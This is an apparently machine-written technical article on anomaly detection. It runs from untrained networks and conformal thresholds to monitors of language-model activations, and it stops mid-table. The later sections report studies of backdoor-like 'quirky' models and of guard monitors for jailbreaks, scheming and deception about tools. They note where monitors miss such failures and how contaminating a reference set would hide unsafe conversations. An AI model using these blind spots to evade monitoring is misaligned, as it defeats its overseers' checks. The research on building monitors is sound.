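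SSDnet ranked first on both sets, but only the grid result is evidence for an untrained network. For the fabric, Moradi and colleagues trained SSDnet entirely on a similarity measure from VGG19, a network pretrained on ImageNet. They also used a different score for knots, one type of fabric defect, though an engineer wouldn't know the defect type in advance. They say the method's main limitation is that its settings need tuning by hand for each kind of image.

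### Comparison with reference-set detectors

Moradi and colleagues did not compare SSDnet with detectors that use a reference set. PRISM-V and SubspaceAD have average pixel AUROCs of 96.2% and 98.2% over all 15 categories of MVTec AD, whereas SSDnet's 99% comes from a single, very regular category. Spectral residual, a 2007 method without a neural network, reaches 97% on that category. The numbers therefore don't show that one photograph is as good as a reference set.

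SSDnet also solves an easier problem. It was tested only on photographs known to contain a defect, and its task was to find where the defect was. For the grids, it rescales each photograph's map of scores to run from 0 to 1, so even a flawless grid would have a pixel with a score of 1. To decide whether a grid is defective, engineers would need scores that are comparable between photographs, and photographs of flawless grids to set the threshold.

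### Large defects and rare normal parts

Patch shuffling also shows why a single-image detector can fail. Suppose the shuffling is so thorough that the network produces the same patch everywhere. The patch that minimizes the total squared error is the average of all the patches. If a share s of them have the same defect, the defect appears in the average at s times its original contrast. The squared error is then proportional to (1 − s)² on defective patches and s² on good ones.

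When one patch in 256 is defective, nearly all the error is on that patch. If the defect covers 30% of the picture, the errors are 0.49 on defective patches and 0.09 on good ones. If it covers more than 50%, the good patches have higher errors than the defective ones. A real network doesn't average the patches this completely, but it can still learn a large or repeated defect as part of the pattern.

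Rare normal parts cause false alarms for the same reason. The hole in a nut, for example, looks like nothing else in the photograph. A reference set solves this problem because all 500 good nuts in it have a hole in the middle. Single-image detection therefore suits mesh, cloth and other uniform materials better than objects made of distinct parts.

### Unusual pixels in hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral camera records light at many wavelengths for each pixel, often more than 100, so it can distinguish materials that look alike to the eye. In a picture taken from the air, an anomaly is a small patch with an unusual spectrum. Most of the picture is background, which suits a detector that works from a single image.

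AUTO-AD, a detector of this kind, fits a convolutional autoencoder to one scene, using random noise as the input. Müller, Gogineni and colleagues describe how it discourages the network from copying anomalies in *Autoencoder-based Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection using Kernel Principal Component Pre-Processing*. Every 100 iterations, it gives each pixel a new weight, equal to the largest error in the scene minus that pixel's own error. If three pixels have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, their weights become 0.9, 0.8 and 0. Training then no longer pushes the network to improve its copy of the third pixel. This helps if that pixel is an anomaly, but it also preserves the error on any background that the network is slow to learn.

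Müller and colleagues ran AUTO-AD on 13 scenes of airports, beaches and cities. Its AUROC ranged from 55.1% to 99.9% and averaged 87.2%. The RX detector, which computes each pixel's Mahalanobis distance from the scene's background, averaged 94.8% and did better on 10 of the 13. In the paper's maps, AUTO-AD had trouble removing the background.

First compressing the spectra with kernel principal component analysis, a nonlinear method, raised AUTO-AD's average to 97.4%. Müller and colleagues chose the compression settings based on detection performance, so the average may be lower on new scenes.

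### When to stop, and what it costs

When Alkhouri and colleagues removed noise from four photographs of cats, using the same initial random weights and training settings, each photograph had a different best stopping time. AUTO-AD stops after 1,000 iterations or when its loss has nearly stopped changing, but neither condition shows whether the network has already copied the anomaly. *A Discrepancy Aware Framework for Robust Anomaly Detection* (2023) notes that even networks trained only on normal images sometimes reconstruct anomalies well.

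*Towards the Automation of Deep Image Prior* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) proposes an automatic stopping rule, which adds known artificial noise to the picture and measures how much of it appears in the network's copy. The rule was more than 95% accurate in 38 of 40 experiments. But it is designed to find the best restored picture, and a perfect restoration of a cracked nut includes the crack. A detector has to stop before the crack appears, which may be well before the picture looks best. Researchers are still studying overfitting even for noise removal, as in *Preventing Overfitting in Deep Image Prior for Hyperspectral Image Denoising* (2026).

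Fitting a new network to every photograph is also slow. Tachella and colleagues needed an average of 806 seconds per photograph on a graphics card. At that speed, a factory that makes one nut per second would need about 800 such cards. Newer cards are faster, but a frozen network needs only one pass per photograph. For hyperspectral images, AUTO-AD is demanding for computers on board aircraft or satellites, so *Lightweight Autonomous Autoencoders for Timely Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* presents a smaller version with similar accuracy.

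### The deep decoder

One way to avoid choosing a stopping time is to use a network that is too small to copy everything. Reinhard Heckel and Paul Hand designed the deep decoder for this purpose. It starts with a small block of random numbers, z₀, and repeatedly enlarges it:

$$z_{i+1}=\mathrm{cn}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(U_i z_i W_i)\big)$$

Here Uᵢ enlarges the block by fixed, smooth interpolation, Wᵢ contains the adjustable weights, which mix the channels in the same way at every position, and cn normalises each channel. A version with 64 channels has about 25,000 weights and produces a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 values. According to Scarlett and colleagues, a deep decoder with 30 times fewer weights than the image has values can represent natural images with little loss of quality.

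Such a network can't copy much random noise. As a rule of thumb, p weights can reproduce a share p/n of the energy of noise with n values, or about 3% here. The proven bound for a two-layer version is weaker:

$$\min_w\lVert G(w)-\eta\rVert^2\ge\lVert\eta\rVert^2\Big(1-c\,\frac{p\log n}{n}\Big)$$

where G(w) is the network's output with weights w, η is the noise and c is a constant. With these numbers, the fraction after c is 0.43, so the bound guarantees nothing if c is above 2.3.

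Using the deep decoder as a detector means choosing the network's size instead of when to stop training. If the network is too small, normal edges remain in the error map, and if it is too large, it reproduces the crack. The bound doesn't determine the right size because it applies to random noise. A crack has structure, and a smooth stain may take very few weights to reproduce. Scarlett and colleagues also observe that untrained networks often restore images best when they have more weights than the image has values, and such networks can overfit again.

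### Fitted networks and frozen features

The deep image prior shows that a network's architecture affects what it learns first when fitted to an image, but not that frozen random weights produce useful features. The original method never passes the image through the network, so there is no embedding to compare with those of other images. Tachella and colleagues' experiments with noise as the input also show how much the fitting matters, since the method failed when the hidden features stayed close to their random starting values.

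Another of their experiments comes closer to testing frozen features. With the noisy photograph as the input, plain gradient descent reached 26.8 to 27.5 dB, depending on the architecture. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they calculated the similarity between patches directly from the formula for how random ReLU layers shrink angles. Filtering the photographs with these similarities, without training a network, gave 28.3 dB and took about 3 seconds per photograph.

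Random convolutional features can therefore identify similar patches well enough to remove noise. But PSNR averages the error over the whole picture, and a hairline crack covers so few pixels that a filter could erase it and still score well. A high PSNR therefore doesn't show that frozen features reveal cracks, which tests of detectors such as PRISM-V examine directly.

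## Thresholds, false alarms and repeatability

Whichever detector the engineers choose, they have to decide how high a nut's score must be before someone inspects the nut. If they pick this threshold by eye, they won't know how many good nuts it will flag. They can estimate that by scoring good nuts that weren't used to build the detector.

### From a score to a p-value

Suppose the engineers keep n good nuts out of the reference set. For each new nut, they count how many of these held-out nuts score at least as high and compute the conformal p-value:

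$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{held-out scores at least as high}\}}{n+1}$$

If three of 99 held-out nuts score at least as high as the new one, the new nut's p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. The engineers raise an alarm when the p-value is at or below a limit they chose beforehand.

If the new nut is good, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 scores. It has a 4% chance of landing in the top four, so a limit of 0.04 flags 4% of good nuts. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the detector works, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

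A nut that scores higher than all n held-out nuts gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). A limit of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 held-out nuts. With 998, the smallest p-value is 1/999, slightly above the limit, and no nut could set off an alarm. The factory's 500 good nuts are too few for this limit, even if none of them went into the reference set.

An untrained detector also needs held-out nuts to set its threshold. Although its weights don't depend on the data, its mean and covariance are estimated from the reference nuts and fit them better than other nuts. With 100 Gaussian features and 400 reference nuts, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 100 for the reference nuts and 134 for new good nuts. A threshold that only 5% of the reference nuts exceed would flag about seven in ten new good nuts.

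### What the guarantee covers

The reasoning assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping a new good nut with any of the held-out nuts wouldn't change any probabilities. Nuts photographed under the old lamp and the new one aren't exchangeable. Neither are overlapping stretches of a vibration recording, because one odd reading raises several scores in a row. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes how such overlap, and models that keep adapting to new data, can make a monitor's scores more dependent on one another.

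Even with exchangeable nuts, the guarantee holds only on average over possible held-out sets. With 999 held-out nuts and a limit of 0.001, the threshold is the highest held-out score. If that score happens to be low, the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as the engineers use that threshold. The actual false alarm rate is more than twice the intended 0.1% for about one held-out set in seven.

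Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, therefore developed larger, more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets. For a share of 90%, one of their adjustments needs about 4,600 held-out examples before a p-value can reach 0.001. They also found that combining p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies can raise too many false alarms, because the p-values share the same held-out examples and so depend on one another. With a batch three times as large as the held-out set, a standard method of combining them gives false alarms 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

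The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the detector will catch cracked nuts. A detector that gave every nut a random score would also have valid p-values, and with a limit of 0.05 it would flag 5% of good nuts and 5% of cracked ones.

### Rare anomalies

To see what an AUROC means for alarms, suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies have the same spread but a higher mean κ. The difference between a random anomaly's score and a random normal score has mean κ and standard deviation √2, so

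$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below z. For an AUROC of 86.4%, PRISM-T's average on numerical tables, κ is 1.55. A false alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at 1.64, so 46% of anomalies exceed it. A rate of 0.1% puts it at 3.09, and only 6% do.

Now suppose a million inputs include 100 anomalies.

| False alarm rate | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
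|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | about 50,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 1,000 | 0.6% |

At the looser limit, someone would have to inspect more than a thousand flagged inputs for each anomaly found. To catch 50 of the anomalies with 50 false alarms, a detector with Gaussian scores would need an AUROC of 99.7% and a limit of 0.00005. Setting that limit requires 19,999 held-out examples.

These figures depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) compares two hypothetical detectors, each with an AUROC of 90%. The first ranks most anomalies fairly high but few at the very top, so it catches only 0.9% of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The second ranks many anomalies at the very top and others much lower, and it catches 46% at the same rate. An engineer who needs few false alarms should therefore measure the detection rate at the intended false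 alarm rate instead of estimating it from the AUROC.

Hennhöfer and Preisach studied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the average share of false alarms among all alarms at or below a chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. With α = 10%, 1,000 held-out examples and a batch of 1,000 inputs, of which 5% were anomalies, the first detector found 0.02% of the anomalies and the second found 49.5%.

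This procedure can also need a lot of held-out data. With α = 10% in the example of a million inputs, the 100 anomalies need p-values of 0.00001 or lower to set off alarms, unless some normal inputs also have very low p-values. Even a perfect detector would need at least 99,999 held-out examples to produce p-values that small.

### Different seeds, different alarms

A conformal p-value is valid for any seed fixed in advance, but another seed may flag different nuts. Suppose 80% of the variance in good nuts' scores is the same for every seed and 20% is specific to each seed, so the scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.8. Over thousands of nuts the seed-specific parts average out, so both seeds have the same AUROC. But if the scores are Gaussian and each seed flags the 1% of good nuts with the highest scores, the second seed flags only about 38% of the good nuts that the first one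 flags.

Averaging the scores over several seeds reduces this disagreement, but it can't correct errors that all the seeds share. With ten seeds, the seed-specific part falls from 20% of the original variance to 2%, and two separate groups of ten seeds agree on about three quarters of the flagged nuts. If anomalies score higher by the same amount for every seed, averaging also raises the AUROC from 86.4% to 88.7%. The p-value stays valid as long as the engineers average the held-out scores the same way.

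Published measurements mostly concern average performance. Yi and colleagues report that, on a typical ADBench dataset, the standard deviation of AUROC over five seeds was 0.9 percentage points for PRISM-T and 1.7 for Deep Isolation Forest. Averages over all 47 datasets vary less. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026), they varied by less than one point for 17 of 19 methods with clean reference data, although each seed also changed which records went into the reference set.

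Yi and colleagues did not measure whether individual records keep their ranks, and no such measurement seems to exist for frozen random networks. Related methods give mixed evidence:

- *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) compared the 0.1% most anomalous particle collisions under different seeds of a trained model and found the ranking very robust.
- *Unveiling the Flaws* (2024) ran a trained time-series detector with 25 seeds. Its F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms and is 1 at best, was above 0.8 for some seeds and below 0.3 for others.
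- *Isolation Distributional Kernel* (2020) tested a detector that divides the data at random, without a neural network. Over ten seeds, its scores became more stable as it averaged more random divisions.

The choice of reference nuts is another source of chance. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, studied detectors that measure the distance to the mean of a class. If the reference set has standard deviation σ in the direction of the new input, a fresh draw of n reference examples changes the score by about

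$$T\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

The verdict flips with probability roughly Φ(−|s − t|/T), where s is the score and t the threshold. With σ = 2 and n = 400, T is 0.1, so a nut that scores 0.1 above the threshold has a 16% chance of falling below it with another reference set. Lee and Kang used trained features and mainly straight-line distance. The Mahalanobis distance also depends on an estimated covariance matrix, which can add variation.

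Engineers can measure both effects on their own data by refitting the detector with new seeds and with reference sets redrawn at random from the original one. An untrained detector for tables is quick enough to fit that they could do this hundreds of times. They could then have a person check the nuts whose verdict often changes between refits.

### Choosing a seed after seeing the results

Suppose an engineer suspects that a nut is faulty and tries up to 20 seeds until one gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the seeds' results were independent, a good nut would fail this test 64% of the time. In practice the results are correlated, so the rate is lower, but it can still exceed 5%. The same problem arises if the engineer picks the seed that flags the most nuts in today's batch. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) likewise notes that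 running a test with two settings and keeping the more significant result introduces a bias.

When researchers keep the version of a detector from whichever stage of training did best on the test data, the apparent gain may be luck. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) studied this practice in detectors for unusual graphs. For two of the detectors, the best stage for one random seed did worse than the last stage on another seed.

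The safest remedy is to fix the seed before looking at any results. An engineer can also choose the seed with separate data and then compute p-values from new held-out nuts. If someone has already tried 20 seeds, multiplying the smallest p-value by 20 restores the guarantee, but the detector then misses more anomalies.

Another solution is to combine results from different seeds using e-values. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 for normal inputs, so a normal input has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The average of several e-values is still an e-value, even when they depend on one another. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) uses this property to combine repeated random runs. However, *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) points out that some runs may give an anomaly an e-value of zero, so averaging weakens the evidence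 for all but the clearest anomalies.

### When the reference set ages

A threshold can become wrong even if the detector never changes. Suppose the threshold is set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and wear on the machine then gradually raises the scores of good nuts. If the scores are Gaussian, a rise of half a standard deviation increases the false alarm rate to about 0.5%, and a rise of one standard deviation increases it to 1.8%, or 18,000 false alarms per million good nuts instead of 1,000.

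The most direct remedy is to inspect a few recent nuts regularly and replace the oldest held-out ones with those that pass. If the drift also changes the embeddings, the reference mean and covariance need to be updated with the nuts that pass too. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) avoids inspections by estimating p-values from earlier scores in the same recording, but a slow fault can still become part of the reference.

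Reweighting can help when only the mix of products has changed. If the factory starts making more large nuts, the engineers can give the large nuts in the held-out set more weight. Hennhöfer and Preisach explain that this restores valid p-values if the weights are correct and the held-out set covers all the new products. Reweighting doesn't work for a new type of nut, because the held-out set has no examples of it.

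### Testing again and again

A monitor that tests a new batch every day at the 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, if the batches are independent. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

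Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used such a test with language models that should answer only certain requests, such as questions about a bank account. Their detector scores the model's activations and flags inputs with a conformal threshold. The sequential part is a running product that starts at 1:

$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(\frac{p_1}{\bar\varepsilon}\right)^{R_i}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-\bar\varepsilon}\right)^{1-R_i}$$

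Here Rᵢ is 1 if the detector flags input i and 0 otherwise, ε̄ is the calibrated false alarm rate, and p₁ is a higher rate chosen in advance. If the detector never flags inputs at a rate above ε̄, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

With ε̄ = 5% and p₁ = 20%, each flagged input multiplies the product by 4, and every other input multiplies it by 0.84. Three flagged inputs at the start bring it to 64, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. If 20% of inputs are flagged from the start, the product typically reaches the threshold after about 21 inputs. If the rate only rises to 10%, the product tends to shrink, so a test with p₁ = 20% will probably miss the change.

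A long normal period also slows this test. After 1,000 normal inputs, the product is so small that reaching 20 would take about 700 inputs at the 20% rate. Tests designed to detect a change keep starting new products, so old normal data don't delay the alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) develops tests of this kind that need no model of the data. They can limit either the probability of a false alarm or how often false alarms occur.

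Li and colleagues mainly used a linear classifier trained on examples of unsupported requests, but they also tested the Mahalanobis distance on the same activations. The table gives the results for the Mahalanobis distance, and its last column shows how often the sequential test raised an alarm.

| New inputs | AUROC (%) | Inputs flagged (%) | Sequential alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different text | 100 | 100 | 100 |
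| Text from another task | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Banking questions to a travel service | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Unsupported banking requests | 70 | 18 | 76 |
| Paraphrases of supported requests | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More normal text | 50 | 5 | 1 |

With text from another task, the AUROC was 84% but no input exceeded the threshold, so the sequential test had no flagged inputs to accumulate. With unsupported banking requests, the AUROC was lower and the detector flagged only 18% of the inputs, but this was far enough above 5% that the sequential test usually raised an alarm. Sequential testing can reveal a changed population even when the detector misses most individual anomalies.

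The guarantee still depends on the held-out set, and an unlucky one can make the true false alarm rate exceed ε̄ even though nothing has changed. Li and colleagues also shuffled their test inputs, but they note that real requests may change over time or in response to earlier rejections.

Comparisons between sequential and ordinary tests also need care. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that a sequential test seemed better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when few inputs were unusual, but the advantage came from differences in the reference information the two tests received.

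### Checks on the factory's own data

A p-value doesn't measure how well a detector finds cracks, so the engineers have to test that themselves. They can draw cracks of various widths and contrasts on photographs of held-out good nuts. The share of these images that score above the actual threshold shows how faint a crack can be before the detector misses it. For batch tests, they can darken all the photographs by 1%, 2% or 5% and count how often the test raises an alarm.

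The detector may flag a planted crack because of traces left by the editing. To rule this out, the engineers can edit other photographs in the same way without adding a crack, and check that the false alarm rate stays the same. They also need enough planted cracks to estimate the miss rate. If the detector catches all 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 cracks without a miss. The test set also needs a few real cracks, because drawn ones may be easier to detect.

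To test whether the random network is useful, the engineers can apply the same scoring rule and false alarm limit to raw pixels, random features and pretrained features from the same photographs. If raw pixels reveal as many cracks as random features, the random network adds nothing. If only pretrained features reveal the cracks, the problem is the random features. If all three fail, the problem may be the camera's resolution or the reference set.

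Finally, the engineers should test changes that don't matter, such as fingerprints, a slightly rotated nut or a different camera. In *Failing Loudly*, a harmless tilt in handwritten sixes triggered a shift detector. The problem was more serious in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the Mahalanobis distance flagged every paraphrase of a supported banking request but only 18% of unsupported requests. An operator who trusted it would have rejected valid requests and let most unsupported ones through.

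Adding harmless variants to the reference set increases the variance in the directions in which they differ from the other references, which lowers their scores. Real anomalies that differ in those directions will also score lower, so the engineers would have to repeat the planted-crack test afterwards.

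## Unusual activations and outputs in language models

A language model computes activations at every layer before it produces any output. An operator can record these activations for a few thousand acceptable conversations and flag new conversations whose activations lie far from that reference set, as the engineers do with photographs of nuts. Such a monitor might catch a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) or an answer that deceives the user, even if nobody has seen that kind of failure before. The monitor could use random weights at either of two points, and the choice affects what it can detect.

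### Two places for the random weights

In the first design, a random matrix or random layer compresses the activations of a trained language model, and a detector scores the result. Training has arranged these activations partly by meaning, and a random projection roughly preserves the distances between them. If the activations of harmful requests are far from those of harmless ones, most will still be far from them after the projection. No projection can separate harmful requests from harmless ones that have the same activations.

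The main benefit of the projection is a smaller covariance matrix, which needs fewer reference conversations to be invertible. For activations with 4,096 values, the matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries and no inverse unless the reference set contains more than 4,096 conversations. After a projection to 128 values, it has 8,256 distinct entries, and a few hundred conversations are enough to make it invertible.

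In the second design, an untrained network reads the text itself. It starts by giving each token (a word or part of a word) a random vector. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so "kill" is about as far from "end" as from any other word. In "How do I kill this process", a question about a frozen computer program, replacing "kill" with "end" hardly changes the meaning, but replacing "process" with "person" makes the request dangerous. Both new sentences share five of their six words with the original, so if the network adds up the word vectors, each has a cosine similarity of about 5/6, or 0.83, to the original. Later random layers can respond to word order, but they have no information about which words mean similar things.

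Activations can also contain information that isn't in the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) added a fixed random vector to the activations of the language model Qwen3-14B, with a positive or negative sign chosen at random. Monitors trained on the activations learned to identify the sign. A network that read only the text would have had to guess, because the text was unrelated to the sign. The test is artificial, but the same limit applies whenever the wording of an answer doesn't reveal the model's reasons for it.

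A random projection can hide some cues that the raw activations contain. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) links a greater departure from familiar data to sparser activations, which have fewer active values. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1, but only the first is sparse. If the entries of the projection matrix are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the outputs for the two vectors have the same distribution over random draws of the matrix. An operator who wants to use sparsity should therefore measure it before the projection.

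As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to test either design on its own as a detector of unsafe behaviour. Conclusions about them have to come from the mathematics of random projections, systems that combine a random projection with trained parts, and tests of detectors that use the full activations.

### Random projections in working systems

Diffusion language models draft a passage and revise it over many steps. Sometimes the answer settles halfway through, even though it is wrong. Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *LOCKR*, trained a detector to recognise these cases from the activations up to that point. They recorded activations at four moments, from four layers and up to 16 token positions, which makes 256 vectors. They then multiplied each vector h by a fixed matrix R with 128 columns:

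$$z=hR,\qquad R_{ab}=\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{128}}$$

Each layer has its own matrix, with random signs. With 128 columns, the squared distance between two vectors typically changes by about an eighth or less. A recurrent network then read the 256 compressed vectors in order and learned from labelled examples to separate right answers from wrong ones.

To rule out cues visible without the activations, Zhao and colleagues paired right and wrong answers that were alike on 18 visible measures, such as the model's confidence and the number of times its answer changed. On these pairs, detectors that used only the visible measures had AUROCs of 53.6% to 64.9% across five combinations of model and dataset, while the detector that used the compressed activations reached 77.3% to 83.9%. The random projection must therefore have preserved a good deal of information about correctness. How much it lost is unclear,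 because all the activation-based detectors in this comparison used compressed activations.

A detector that used no labels would probably have failed on some of these data. About 60% of all generations from LLaDA-2, one of the two models, settled early on a wrong answer. A reference set sampled from that model's ordinary output would consist mostly of such mistakes, so they would not be unusual.

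Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechAudit-40*, come closer to an untrained detector because part of their score is a Mahalanobis distance fitted only to harmless inputs. The other part is a classifier trained on attacks. They also compress activations from many layers with a fixed random projection. Across five models and 40 types of attack, the combined score caught 81.1% of attacks of types missing from the training data, at a false alarm rate of 0.70%. When they left a whole category of related attacks out of training, it caught 78.1%. These results show that a random projection can be part of an effective monitor, but not how many attacks the Mahalanobis distance would catch without the trained classifier.

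### A faulty rule under some names

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for cases where a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, whether or not the output looks wrong. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) created such cases in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly if the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a "Bob-like" name. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and other topics.

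The reference set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to separate the two kinds of behaviour on harder questions, with names that were not in the reference set. Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores, including these:

| Features | Score | Mean AUROC, Mistral (%) | Mean AUROC, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 93.6 | 79.1 |
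| Activations | Local outlier factor | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 81.6 | 74.1 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 85.0 | 73.0 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 82.7 | 63.9 |

The local outlier factor compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are. Attribution features estimate how much replacing parts of the activations would change the answer. The quantum entropy score starts from the Mahalanobis distance and gives extra weight to the direction in which the new data vary most relative to the reference set. It therefore needs a batch of unlabelled new data that already includes anomalies, so an operator can't rely on it to catch the first failure.

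No detector worked on every model and task. For each arithmetic task, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 97% on both models. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC across all detectors was 90.9% for Mistral and 49.4% for Llama, although both models had learned the faulty rule. An operator could therefore have learned little about how a detector would perform on one model by testing it on the other.

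Some of the success came from recognising names, because every normal prompt in the original version of the task contained the name Alice. Johnston and colleagues repeated the test with 16 names of each kind, using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. Detection stayed about the same or got worse, often much worse, on every task except modular addition. On that task, Mistral had not learned to behave differently under the two sets of names, but the detectors still separated the prompts well, so they must have responded to something other than the faulty behaviour.

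The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer by luck. On those questions, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 82.8% for Mistral, compared with 79.0% on questions where the rule gives a wrong answer. This could be a strength, because a good detector of unusual processes should raise an alarm even when the answer is right. But the detector may also still have picked up traces of the names, and the averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

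Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.99 between the Mahalanobis distance and a count of new features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. With attribution features it was only 0.60. Detectors that start from the same activations therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. This matters for the first design because a random projection of those activations would probably follow the same pattern, since it changes the data less than a sparse autoencoder does.

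### Failures missing from the training data

A guard model is a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models were trained on most known kinds of failure, so researchers can't easily test how they handle a new kind. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure. They present their benchmark, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

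They combined each guard model's score with an anomaly score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

λ was set as large as possible without reducing detection of familiar unsafe conversations. One anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activations from those of safe conversations. Another was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught when 1% of familiar safe conversations set off an alarm. The base model was Gemma 2 9B.

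| Kind of failure | Guard model (%) | With perplexity (%) | With Mahalanobis distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
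| Average | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 |

The Mahalanobis distance helped with all seven kinds of failure. With both anomaly scores, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters caught 29.9% of the failures on average, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by a model about 20 times as large without the scores. But the best combination in the table still missed more than 90% of the cases of deception about tools and of insecure code. Perplexity is particularly weak at detecting deception about tools because a false claim that a function call succeeded takes only a few tokens, which hardly change the average over a long conversation.

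The gain also depended on which activations Feng and colleagues used. The guard model's own activations, taken at the last token, raised the average by 6.8 percentage points. Activations from the same base model before guard training raised it by 0.7 points at the last token, and by 1.3 points with the best of three ways of combining tokens. General knowledge of language therefore accounted for about 1 point of the gain, and training on safety examples accounted for several more. An untrained network applied to the text has neither this knowledge nor this training. A random projection of the guard model's activations might keep much of the 6.8-point gain, but Feng and colleagues did not test one.

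The guard model flagged none of 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, an unfamiliar language, while its combination with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The same combination missed more than nine in ten cases of hidden tool use.

Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarm rate on other Swahili conversations to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. The formula for a contaminated reference set helps explain how so few examples can matter. If the added examples make up a share ε of the reference set and lie close together, their common shift can add at most (1 − ε)/ε to a squared distance. The training set has 85,164 conversations, safe and unsafe together. If the reference set came from its safe part, ε is at least 0.023% and the limit is at most about 4,300. Squared distances in these experiments typically ran from 2,500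 to 10,000, so a limit this large can make a large difference.

Feng and colleagues present this as an easy way to remove false alarms once someone has checked that the conversations are harmless. The check is essential because accidentally including 20 unsafe conversations of one kind in the reference set would hide later ones in the same way.

### Text length as a hidden cue

Unsafe prompts in test collections are often much longer than ordinary ones. In the data for *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs* (Saghir, 2026), jailbreaks were about 3.2 times as long as harmless prompts. Counting tokens, without any model, gave an AUROC of 87.4% for jailbreaks and 91.9% for spam.

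To remove this advantage, Saghir sorted the texts into ten groups by length and kept equal numbers of normal and unusual texts in each group. Three scores based on attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, then fell to average AUROCs of 49.1%, 51.1% and 52.7% over four tasks. One of them was the entropy of the attention weights, which is highest when a token draws equally on all T available tokens:

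$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac1T\ln\frac1T=\ln T$$

The maximum attention entropy is 3.0 nats for 20 tokens and 4.2 nats for 64. An untrained model with small random weights spreads its attention almost evenly, so its attention entropy would depend almost entirely on the length of the input.

Saghir's comparison of layers is the closest available evidence on the second design. The detector scored each text by its average distance to the ten nearest reference texts, first in layer 0 of Qwen3-0.6B, which holds the model's stored token vectors, and then in the last layer.

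| Unusual texts | Layer 0, all lengths (%) | Layer 0, matched lengths (%) | Last layer, matched lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
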